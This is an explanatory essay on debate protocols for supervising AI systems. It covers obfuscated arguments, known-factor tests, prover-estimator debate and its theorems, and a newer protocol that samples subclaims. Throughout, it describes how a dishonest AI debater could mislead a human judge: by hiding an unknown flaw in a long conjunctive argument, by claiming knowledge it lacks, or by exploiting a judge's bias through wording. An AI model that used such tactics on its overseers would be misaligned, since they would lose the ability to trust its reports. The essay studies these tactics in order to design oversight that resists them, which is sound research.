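One objection is that the two arguments in the factoring example don't look alike. One is a proof with about 3,000 multiplications. In the other, a debater claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 (about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸) divides RSA-2048, without having tried them. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post asked why the judge couldn't verify the whole honest argument. A judge with a computer could do that for RSA-2048.

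Barnes and Christiano accept most of this. They think the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as evidence for the primality proof but not for the argument about factors. They also expect that people could learn to recognise dishonest arguments of this type and forbid them. But they claim that other obfuscated arguments, such as the physics trees, are harder to recognise.

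They consider two features that might give such arguments away. One is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached its belief, but the same is often true of an honest argument. An honest debater may have used shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no reason to trust, so it has to justify each shortcut or make a longer argument that avoids it. The critic of the unsafe bridge, for example, recognised the bad design from experience, and any argument it writes for the judge will look nothing like the way it reached that conclusion.

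Obfuscated arguments are also long, complicated and conjunctive. Honest arguments can be too, so a ban on long conjunctive arguments would rule out many correct ones.

A commenter suggested letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work, because an expert's suspicion may rest on experience. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but be unable to tell a layperson why. She added that an obfuscated argument can succeed without fooling the expert, as long as the expert can't explain to the judge what is wrong with it.

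The judge can't use the critics' track record to tell them apart, because the debaters are normally copies of the same model and share one record. People do trust experts whose reasons they can't follow, usually because those experts have been right before. A judge who knew that a critic's suspicions about bridges had been right in 95 cases out of 100 would have good grounds to reject the unsafe bridge. But the dishonest critic of the sound bridge will also claim to be suspicious, and can point to the same 95 cases. The record would help only if the judge could see what the model really thought of the design, and the judge sees only what each copy finds it useful to say.

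Barnes's reply therefore explains well why debate works poorly for this sort of knowledge. She concluded that debate is probably a bad way to supervise what a model learns from patterns in data, as opposed to step-by-step reasoning, and that other methods must supplement it. One candidate is imitative generalisation, which aims to let people supervise such knowledge.

The reply doesn't establish how often the difficulty arises. Experts can often put at least part of a suspicion into words. A physicist who distrusts a long argument about forces might show the judge a short argument from the conservation of energy, and the judge could reasonably ask why the two arguments conflict. An experiment could measure whether laypeople would usually side with the right expert after such an exchange, but Barnes and Christiano's physics debates did not.

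### Errors that honest authors miss

The comparison between the two bridges is too favorable to honest authors because it assumes that all their steps are right. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years. When an honest argument contains an error its author doesn't know about, a critic who says there is a flaw somewhere is right, even if only guessing.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the error.

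Kempe's method frees up a colour for an uncoloured region by recolouring others. A chain starts from a red region and takes in its yellow neighbours, their red neighbours, and so on until it can't grow any further. Swapping red and yellow throughout the chain never gives two neighbours the same colour. In one case, Kempe's proof uses two swaps, one in a chain of red and yellow and another in a chain of red and green. Either swap alone is harmless, but on some maps the two together turn a yellow region and a neighbouring green region red. Charles Jean de la Vallée-Poussin demonstrated the problem in 1896 with a map of only 15 regions.

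Kempe's conclusion was true all the same, although the first correct proof came only in 1976 and relied on a computer. If a critic had said in 1885 that Kempe's proof had a flaw somewhere, the critic would have been right about the proof but wrong to infer that some maps need five colours. And if somebody had defended the proof by saying that a competent mathematician would have found any flaw by then, the defence would have sounded reasonable and been mistaken. (Kempe's proof was short enough to read in full, though, and nobody had the job of attacking it. A debater who stood to gain from finding the error might have needed much less than 11 years.)

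Research on obfuscated arguments has itself produced an example, in an earlier preprint of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Its main theorem had an error, which the July 2026 version corrects. The error was in the definition of a stable argument, which has to limit how much small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can affect the conclusion. The preprint used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

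These can differ greatly in an obfuscated argument, as they do for the last calculation of the unsafe bridge. Chen, Li and Xun, the paper's last three authors, found and fixed the error.

AI systems that write mathematics make such mistakes too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof and in one only to correct an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three manuscripts and suspected people would find more.

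The withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2 per cent. A critic who had picked one at random on the day of the release and claimed that it had a flaw somewhere would usually have been unable to show one, but could have said truthfully that some of the manuscripts had flaws. A dishonest critic of the sound bridge can likewise say truthfully that some long calculations have flaws.

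Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and that none of the three OpenAI withdrew were among them. Since the computer checks every line, no critic has to point out where to look. But somebody first has to write the whole argument in a formal language, which is possible for a theorem about maps but much harder for a claim that rests on people's judgement, such as whether a study was well designed.

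## Rules that penalise a debater for not knowing where the flaw is

In recursive debate, a dishonest debater can claim that no number from 10 to 17 divides 323 without knowing whether this is true. It faces no penalty for claiming to know unless its opponent happens to find the factor, 17. Researchers have proposed two ways to penalise such claims. One is to test the debater on similar questions whose answers its opponent already knows. The other is to let the opponent reply with probabilities, and make the dishonest debater bet against them.

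### Testing a debater on numbers with known factors

The test comes from the 2024 extension of doubly-efficient debate, in which debaters can answer a question with "unknown". The honest debater multiplies two primes it has picked and asks a fresh copy of its opponent about the product. The copy hasn't seen the debate, so it doesn't know what the opponent has claimed.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims to know that 323 has no divisor from 2 to 9 and none from 10 to 17. The honest debater multiplies 13 by 29 and asks a copy about 377. If the copy says that 377 has no divisor from 2 to 10 and none from 11 to 19, the honest debater reveals the factor 13 and the judge divides 377 by it. The judge still doesn't know whether 323 is prime, but it has caught the dishonest debater claiming knowledge it didn't have.

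The copy can do better by running a primality test on 377 and guessing which half contains the factor. It will guess correctly half the time, so it will be correct on 20 test numbers in a row about once in a million attempts. A debater that could tell where the factors are would pass every test.

With numbers of several hundred digits, the honest debater can set a test in a moment and its opponent has no feasible way to work out the answer. But the method depends on two conditions:

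- The honest debater must be able to make up questions of the same kind as the real one, together with their answers.
- The copy must be unable to tell a made-up question from a real one.

The condition about telling the questions apart is easy to break. If one of the honest debater's primes has only ten digits, the copy can find it quickly and suspect a test. RSA-2048 is an even harder case because any copy would recognise such a famous number, so a debater could make false claims about it and be truthful about every other number.

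A commenter on the 2024 proposal pointed out that the copy doesn't have to lie. Even a fresh copy can notice that it doesn't know the factors and answer "I don't know". That answer proves little about the number in the debate, because a debater may know the factors of one number and not of another. An honest debater that had looked up the published factors of one RSA challenge number could correctly say which half of the range contains its smaller factor, and still fail on other products of two large primes.

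The reply conceded that a debater that kept saying "I don't know" would be giving evidence against itself if the judge had reason to believe that the test questions were as hard for the debater as the real question. But the researchers didn't know how to state that assumption mathematically in a useful form. They added that they had a different protocol with better properties forthcoming.

### Questions that nobody can make up together with their answers

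For some problems, the honest debater cannot feasibly write test questions. The 2024 proposal's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. The function takes two strings of *n* binary digits and returns one. Each question gives a random string *x* and asks whether some string *w* makes the output all zeros. To write a test question, the honest debater would need an *x* and a *w* that produce all zeros, and it has no better way to find them than trial and error. With *n* = 256, each attempt has one chance in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, of succeeding.

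Testing becomes possible again if the output can vary. Suppose each question also specifies the output, a string *y*, and asks whether some *w* turns *x* into *y*. The honest debater can then choose *x* and *w* at random and compute *y*, and nobody without *w* can feasibly distinguish this *y* from a random one.

The researchers also considered requiring every question to turn up about as often as its opposite, which would guarantee test questions for any problem. For example, to test a debater that answers questions about routes on a map, the honest debater could pick any route between two towns and get a question it knows the answer to. A route of 10 kilometres or less settles the question "is there a route of at most 10 kilometres?", and a longer one settles the opposite question, "is there a route of more than 10 kilometres?"

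But there is no known fast method for finding long routes that never visit the same place twice, even though short routes are easy to find. A debater that could answer every question about short routes would fail the tests about long ones, which it never claimed it could answer. The restriction would therefore penalise honest debaters too. The researchers left open which problems the test can handle.

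### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which followed in 2025, does without test questions. The prover answers the question and divides claims into subclaims, as before. The estimator never has to say which subclaim is false. It only says how likely each one is to be true, and the prover has to find a probability that is wrong. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate runs as follows:

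1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a small opening reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
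4. A random draw with those probabilities picks one combination, which counts as 1 if the claim holds under it and 0 if it doesn't. A prover that said "too low" gets this number minus the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. A prover that said "too high" gets the same amount with the sign reversed, and one that said "about right" gets nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
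6. At a leaf, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the judge's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The prover gains whatever the estimator loses. So at each step before the leaf, the prover gains on average only if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its old one in the direction the prover named. At the leaf, the prover gains only if the probability is wrong by the judge's standard. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, where ρ measures how far small errors in the subclaims can add up to a large error in the claim they support. For a claim that needs both of two subclaims, ρ is 2.

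The rules also require a fresh copy of the prover, which has seen none of the debate, to supply the lines of the argument that the judge examines at the leaf. The prover therefore can't tailor those lines to how the debate has gone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities from a language model either by sampling several answers and counting how often each appears, or by reading off the probability it assigns to "true" as its next word.

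### The rules applied to 323

Suppose the prover claims that 323 is prime because no number from 2 to 17 divides it. The estimator has run the primality test and gives this claim a probability of zero. The random draw is therefore always "composite", and the prover does not get the opening reward.

The prover then offers the usual subclaims, that there is no divisor from 2 to 9 and none from 10 to 17. The estimator knows that exactly one is false but not which, so it assigns a probability of 1/2 to only the first being false, 1/2 to only the second being false, and zero to both being true or both being false. The claim about 2 to 17 is false in both cases it considers possible, which agrees with its earlier figure of zero.

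The estimator must be able to give probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims. If it could only give each subclaim a probability of 1/2, and the rules treated the two as independent, both would be true in a quarter of the draws. That would contradict the estimator's earlier estimate of zero, and the prover could gain by saying "too low".

The table follows the debate down the path to 17, with an estimator that spreads its doubt evenly over the numbers.

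| Current claim: no divisor | Estimator's earlier probability for it | Both subclaims true | Only the first false | Only the second false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from 2 to 17 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from 10 to 17 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| from 14 to 17 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| from 16 to 17 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

In each row, the estimator's earlier probability equals the probability it now gives to both subclaims being true. Its estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing on average from its bets in these four rounds.

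The debate ends at the leaf "17 does not divide 323", which has a probability of 15/16 according to the estimator. The prover doesn't know any better. If it says "too low" and the leaf is true, it gains 1 − 15/16 = 1/16. If the leaf is false, it loses 15/16. As far as either debater can tell, its average gain is

(15/16)(1/16) − (1/16)(15/16) = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero, because it reverses both signs. In recursive debate, the dishonest debater would have won 15 of 16 debates with the same argument.

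An honest prover says that 323 is composite and supports this with the ten multiplications of the primality test. The estimator agrees with everything, so the prover receives only the opening reward. With four rounds and ρ = 2, that reward is 1/32. The stakes then double each time, from 1/16 in the first round to 1 at the leaf. On average, the prover earns 1/32 for the honest answer and zero for the dishonest one.

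The payments have to depend on the size of the estimator's error. Suppose the prover simply won a point at the leaf for naming the right direction and lost a point for the wrong one. By always saying "too low", it would win 15 times out of 16 and average 7/8 of a point, while knowing nothing about the factors. (The summary of the rules that Brown-Cohen and Irving posted in June 2025 can be read as describing flat stakes of this kind.)

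The honest prover does better only on average, so a short run of debates could easily suggest the opposite. A dishonest prover that always bets "too low" at the leaf gains 1/16, twice the honest reward, in 15 debates out of 16 and loses 15/16 in the other. With 20 rounds, it would beat the honest prover in all but about one debate in a million. The rare loss cancels all the gains, but only if training runs long enough to include it.

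### Why the estimator has to know what the prover knows

Spreading doubt evenly over 16 numbers works only if the prover is equally ignorant. A prover that has noticed that 323 is odd can steer the debate to "8 does not divide 323", say "too low", and gain 1/16 every time.

The estimator can prevent this by using the same school arithmetic. It assigns probability 1 to the leaf for every multiple of 2, 3 or 5, so only 7, 11, 13 and 17 remain as possible divisors. It assigns 3/4 to the leaf for each of these four. A prover that bets "too low" on any of them averages (3/4)(1/4) − (1/4)(3/4), which is zero again.

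The rules work very badly if the prover knows that 17 divides 323 and the estimator doesn't. The prover can claim that 323 is prime, lead the debate to 17 and declare the estimator's figure of 15/16 too high. It then earns 15/16, 30 times the honest reward, for giving a false answer and pointing out the flaw in its own argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving's theory excludes this case by assuming that both debaters have the same heuristics.

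The mathematics builds in this assumption by letting the estimator run the prover's strategy as part of its own. The estimator can check how a copy of the prover would bet before settling on a probability for 17. If the copy would bet "too high", the estimator can lower its figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. On average over many questions, the prover should behave almost identically whether it sees the true answers to the subclaims or answers drawn at random with the estimator's probabilities.

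The estimator does not have to know the answers, so not knowing where the flaw is now hurts the dishonest side. The prover, rather than its opponent, must choose the subclaim and say in which direction the estimator is wrong. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the estimator only has to express its doubt, and the prover has nothing to exploit. For example, if a prover offers 100 subclaims of which one is false, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever true subclaim the prover picks, the estimator is off by only 1 per cent, and by 0.01 per cent after another round of the same tactic.

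In the same way, the reviewer of a program that is probably full of bugs only has to say how likely each function is to misbehave, without finding a bug. If the author doesn't know where the bugs are either, they can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable.

### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a completeness part, which protects honest provers, and a soundness part, which protects the judge from dishonest ones.

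**Completeness.** Suppose the prover can correctly answer every subclaim its argument raises, and the argument is stable, roughly meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. Then the prover has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the depth of the debate. The estimator can't lower this minimum by lying, even with unlimited computing power.

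A debate with a single round of splitting shows why a debater doesn't benefit from lying. The prover correctly claims that a trip to Bali is possible, because the flights fit the budget and the passport will arrive in time. With ρ = 2, the stakes are 1/4 for the opening, 1/2 for the round and 1 for the leaf. An honest estimator agrees, and the prover earns 1/4.

Suppose the estimator instead gives the trip a 20 per cent chance of being possible. The random draw now matches the prover's answer only 20 per cent of the time, so the opening reward falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.05. The prover says "too low" and states its two subclaims. The estimator then has to decide whether to keep lying:

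- If it keeps lying, it has to leave an 80 per cent chance that one of the subclaims is false. The best it can do is to divide this equally, which gives each subclaim a 60 per cent chance of being true. The prover picks the passport and says "too low" again. The judge confirms that the passport will arrive in time, and the prover gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- If it switches to the truth and says that both subclaims are certain, it contradicts its earlier 20 per cent. The prover gains 0.8 at a stake of 1/2, which is also 0.4.

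In both cases the prover ends up with 0.45 instead of 0.25, because the estimator saves 0.2 at the start and loses 0.4 later. The stakes rise each round, so the loss when someone exposes the lie is always larger than what the lie has saved.

**Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a margin η. A prover that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly therefore gets at most 90 per cent of the full reward, plus η. If η is small enough, the prover can gain by correcting the other 10 per cent. This result doesn't require stable arguments, and it holds even if nobody can tell which subclaims are true.

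Together, the two results determine where training should end up. The prover commits to a strategy, taking into account that the estimator will find a good reply to it. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy therefore requires ε to be at most 0.01.

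This requires the prover to be able to answer all the subclaims, and to have stable arguments, for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions. With ρ = 2, that fraction is about 0.03 per cent for four rounds and about five in a billion for 20 rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute part of this strictness to how they define the terms.

The proof can construct the estimator only after the prover's strategy is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent. They also suggest using the prover's average reward against such an opponent to check whether training has worked. If that reward stays clearly below 1/ρ^(*d*+1), the prover is either giving wrong answers or relying on arguments that the rules can't reward.

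All of this applies to averages over many questions. The judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate, so the rules are a way to train models, not to settle a single dispute.

### What the estimator's work costs

Soundness would be of little use if the estimator needed vastly more computing power than the prover, since that imbalance is what made obfuscated arguments a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator as a circuit, and each part of the circuit may run the prover's strategy once. For *q* subclaims per round and a question of length *n*, the size of the circuit is on the order of

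*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η².

It grows in proportion to the length of the question and with the square of the depth, and both are manageable. The margin η has to be small compared with the honest reward. In the debate about 323, setting η to a tenth of that reward would make it 1/320, which contributes a factor of about 100,000.

The number of subclaims, *q*, matters far more. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. It grows this fast because the estimator has to give a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of true and false subclaims. The paper therefore treats *q* as a small fixed number. A dishonest prover that wants to cut a range into 100 intervals would have to halve it repeatedly, which takes seven rounds.

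The formula gives an upper limit for the worst case. The estimator needs no table of combinations for the argument about 323, because one sentence describes its beliefs: exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. It is partly an open question whether some arguments force the estimator to do exponential work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for lower limits on the circuit's size when ρ is held constant.

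### Why a good estimator exists but nobody can compute it

The soundness proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting a bad one. It starts with an estimator that gives every combination of subclaims the same probability, then looks for a test that can tell these probabilities from the true ones. A test is a short calculation that may run the prover's strategy. It succeeds if its average result over many questions differs between the two by at least some small amount δ. If a test succeeds, the construction shifts the estimator's probabilities slightly to reduce the difference and adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. It repeats this until no test succeeds.

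For questions about products of two large primes, an early test might be a bet that the claim "no even number in this range is a factor" should have a higher probability. The correction raises that probability, and later corrections do the same for the equivalent claims about multiples of 3 and 5. Eventually the only remaining errors are ones that nobody could detect without factoring the numbers, and the prover can't gain from those.

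This procedure is standard online gradient descent, and a known theorem limits how many corrections it can need, here to 9 × 2^*q*/δ². For two subclaims and δ = 0.01, the limit is 360,000. The finished estimator answers a new question just by applying the listed corrections in order, so the theorem also limits the work needed for each answer.

The list of corrections is difficult to make. Finding out whether a test succeeds requires comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, and computing those answers can take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their algorithm "cannot be run". The proof shows that a reasonably short list exists but gives no way to construct it.

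In practice, the corrections would have to come from training. The estimator loses points whenever the prover correctly identifies an error, which pushes it to improve, but no theorem guarantees that it will improve enough. Factoring is a favourable case because researchers can generate any number of products whose factors they already know and measure the estimator's errors directly. This would bring back the idea behind the known-factor test as a training method instead of a rule of debate, and would be limited to the same kinds of problem.

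Guan and Hou's experiment, in which small language models learned almost nothing from prover-estimator debates, suggests how hard it can be to train an estimator. They trained the estimator on true-or-false labels from larger language models, rather than on wins and losses. The penalty for each subclaim was the square of the difference between the estimator's probability and the label. A model that always outputs 50 per cent scores 0.25 on this measure, and lower is better. Even with these labels, the estimator's scores fluctuated from round to round and never improved steadily.

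The labels were noisy, so a better set-up might succeed. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator by itself on a carefully chosen set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, then pairing it with a prover. But because the estimator learned from labels, their experiment couldn't test a central claim of the theory, that the rewards alone are enough to make the estimator give honest probabilities.

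### Judges who make mistakes

The theorem assumes the judge's verdict at the leaf is correct. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as believing claims that sound positive and doubting those that sound negative. The prover can exploit such a bias because it chooses the wording of every subclaim.

Suppose the estimator correctly gives an unsafe bridge a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The prover supports its claim of safety with optimistic subclaims that the judge would accept. If the estimator predicts the judge's reaction and gives the subclaims high probabilities, it loses points for contradicting its earlier 10 per cent, and if it gives honest probabilities instead, it loses points when the judge overrules it at the leaf.

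Irving agreed that this is a big issue but thought it lay outside the rules of the debate. He sees debate as a quick way to evaluate a huge tree of human judgements, and if those judgements are biased, going through the whole tree slowly would also give a wrong answer. He thought better rules might still handle some kinds of systematic error.

Random mistakes by the judge can also make an honest prover lose. In the physics debates about the circular track, the dishonest side gave a probability of about 96 per cent to a leaf that the honest side considered certain. If an estimator says 96 per cent, an honest prover would bet "too low" and gain 0.04 if the judge confirms the claim. But if the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, the prover's average result is 0.95 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.96, or a loss of 0.01. The prover would do better to say nothing, even though it is right. It gains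 on average only if the judge confirms true claims more than 96 per cent of the time.

The estimator has a handicap too, because it can't present evidence. In the original form of debate, an opponent could tell the judge that the passport office had closed its expedited service. An estimator can only give the passport subclaim a low probability and wait for the prover to choose it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like to restore the exchange of argument and counterargument, and to stop provers from hiding information in the subclaims they write.

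### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called it a big accomplishment to find a formal version of the problem in which one can prove meaningful things. But she didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, with its reference to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

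Jacob Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch for debate, asked her why and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that the difficulty lay in protecting honest arguments, or she might have thought that proving only that a small estimator exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes confirmed the reason about honest arguments, saying she had always seen the task as telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same. She had always thought soundness alone was achievable, because a judge can get it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new rules don't solve the examples in the original post. She didn't address the question about the estimator, which remains a fair objection to using the theorem as a guide to training.

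Irving was no more optimistic in 2026. By then he was chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he described obfuscated arguments and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can keep up a debate for hours. Experiments with those models therefore can't yet show how a 20-round debate would go under any rules.

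Barnes would prefer a protocol that could detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. The known-factor test was an attempt to detect this ability. Prover-estimator debate doesn't test for it. It rejects arguments that depend delicately on every step, even when the prover knows every step is right.

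## Requiring arguments that a single error cannot overturn

If a false conclusion needs many false subclaims to support it, the opponent can find one by picking at random, without knowing where any of them are. Suppose a debater claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and says that 400 of the 600 published studies are sound and support this. If the claim is false, at most 300 of the 600 really do, so the debater must have misreported at least 100. An opponent that knows nothing about the drug can pick one of the 400 at random and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false report. After 17 picks, its chance of having found one is over 99 per cent.

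The margin matters because a single false report can create a narrow majority. In the earlier example of 50 supporting studies out of 99, checking one of the 50 at random would find that report only one time in 50.

### What the number ρ measures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an argument's stability by how much errors in its subclaims could affect its conclusion. In their definition, every subclaim starts with its true answer, and some answers then become wrong at random. The errors can follow any pattern, including all occurring together, as long as each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

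In the drug example, the most damaging pattern makes a random 100 of the 400 supporting studies wrong. Each study is then wrong with probability 1/4, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. For a conjunctive argument with 100 true subclaims, the most damaging pattern makes one randomly chosen subclaim false. Each subclaim is then false with probability 1/100, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

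The same calculation for 99 studies shows how quickly ρ grows as the majority shrinks.

| Supporting studies claimed, out of 99 | False reports needed to reverse the majority | ρ | Lowest chance that one pick finds a false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The last column is 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. A newer debate protocol is based on this link between stability and random checking.

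### A protocol that samples the subclaims

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the opponent never has to say which subclaim is false, or even how probable each one is. Before the debate, both sides agree on a rule for combining answers, such as "the majority decides" or "every subclaim must hold". They also agree on a limit for ρ. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The first debater divides the disputed claim into subclaims and answers each one true or false. It loses at once if the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the conclusion it is defending.
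2. The opponent calculates ρ for these answers. If ρ is above the limit, the first debater loses at once.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the next round is about that one.

At a leaf, the judge checks the first debater's answer and decides who wins.

The opponent isn't always equally likely to pick each subclaim. Suppose a trip to Bali is a good idea if the passport will arrive in time and at least two of three forecasts predict warm weather. The first debater says that the passport will arrive and that all three forecasts are warm. A lie about the passport could make the conclusion wrong by itself, but otherwise the debater would have to lie about at least two forecasts. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of lies that could reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The smallest total weight that allows this, called ρ, is 2.5 here,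 with 1 for the passport and 1/2 for each forecast. The opponent picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so it picks the passport 40 per cent of the time and each forecast 20 per cent of the time. This gives it at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a lie whenever lies make the conclusion wrong. If it picked all four subclaims equally often, it would find a lone lie about the passport only 25 per cent of the time.

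If the conclusion is wrong, the false answers must have a combined weight of at least 1, out of a total weight of ρ. The opponent therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case the next round starts from a false claim. After *d* rounds, the debate reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, a dishonest debater's chance of losing a debate may be as low as 1/64, so the judge has to run the debate many times. An honest debater that knows all the answers and has a stable argument wins every time, so one loss is enough to expose a lie. Over 300 debates, a dishonest debater has a 99 per cent chance of losing at least once. By comparison, the full tree has 970,299 leaves if every claim divides into 99 subclaims.

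The opponent only needs to understand how the argument is put together. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best probabilities depend on how the prover behaves. But in the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average over many. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but report no training experiments.

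The guarantee relies on a judge who never makes mistakes at the leaves, and repeating the debate makes this assumption more demanding. If the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of leaves, an honest debater loses about three debates in 300. A dishonest debater with ρ = 4 and three rounds might lose only seven or eight of the 300. With six rounds, it would lose about one more debate in 4,000 than an honest debater, which would be very hard to distinguish from the judge's errors.

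### Why different rules would not do much better

Li and colleagues prove a limit on spot checks for judges who can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. This limit means that no other protocol can find the flaw much faster. It holds even when the judge sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest opponent as an assistant and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

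Suppose the argument is sound and the judge asks *m* questions about its leaves. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, then some set of leaves would reverse the conclusion if they were false, yet the probability that the judge looks at any leaf in the set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. A dishonest debater's errors could be in those leaves, and the judge would usually see nothing different.

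With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, ten questions can make a judge at most 16 percentage points more likely to accept the sound argument than the flawed one. A judge who wants to be right 90 per cent of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, needs at least 52 questions. The resources the protocol needs also grow as ρ^*d*, apart from the repetitions needed for extra certainty.

To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use information about human judgement beyond the answers to its questions. In classical proof systems, a checker can do far more when it has the code of the computation it is checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anybody could get such a description of human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would help. A trained model has knowledge of this weaker kind, since it can predict many human verdicts without asking. The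 theorem doesn't account for this, so it doesn't rule out protocols that use what debaters have learned.

### What happens to range-splitting

When a dishonest debater claims that 323 is prime and halves the range from 2 to 17, both subclaims have to be true. Each halving therefore has ρ = 2, and the opponent picks either half with equal probability. After four rounds, the opponent reaches the false leaf with probability 1/16, the same as guessing in an ordinary recursive debate. In general, exposing the flaw after halving to depth *d* takes about 2^*d* debates, which is the number of leaves in the tree. For RSA-2048, halving the whole range up to the square root takes about 1,024 rounds, so exposing the flaw would take more than 10³⁰⁸ debates. Splitting the range into more intervals doesn't change this, because a split into 100 intervals has ρ = 100.

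The judge could instead set the limit below 2. The opponent would then reject the first halving, and the dishonest debater would lose without anyone looking for a factor. Some arguments would still be acceptable. For example, if a conclusion needs two of three subclaims and all three are true, ρ is only 1.5.

But a debater could make the same argument about 307, which is prime. Every subclaim would be true, because no number from 2 to 17 divides 307, and the debater would still lose. The honest argument that 323 is composite would also fail, because it needs all ten of its multiplications to be right. Running the primality test with several values of *x* would give independent evidence at the top of the tree, but one wrong multiplication would still invalidate the test it occurs in, and the limit applies in every round.

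A limit on depth distinguishes the two sides better. The honest argument about RSA-2048 has about 3,000 multiplications, which 12 halvings reduce to single steps. With ρ = 2, the chance of reaching a particular wrong step is 1/4,096. If the dishonest debater also gets only 12 rounds, each of its leaves covers more than 10³⁰³ numbers, too many for any judge to check. However, checking all 3,000 multiplications in the honest argument would take less work than sampling them, because it would take about 19,000 debates to be 99 per cent sure of finding a single wrong one.

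The product of the sensitivities along a path therefore matters more than the value of ρ in any one round. Barnes made a similar point in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She wrote that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. The important thing is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest.

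### The cost to honest debaters

A stable argument for a true conclusion may not exist, or the honest debater may not know one. For example, if the argument that a sound bridge is safe needs 1,000 calculations to all be right, its designer can't replace it with one that needs only most of them to be right. Li and colleagues' protocol rejects the argument if the designer presents all 1,000 calculations at once and the limit is below 1,000. If the designer splits the argument in half instead, the protocol may accept it, but would then need thousands of debates to expose a single error.

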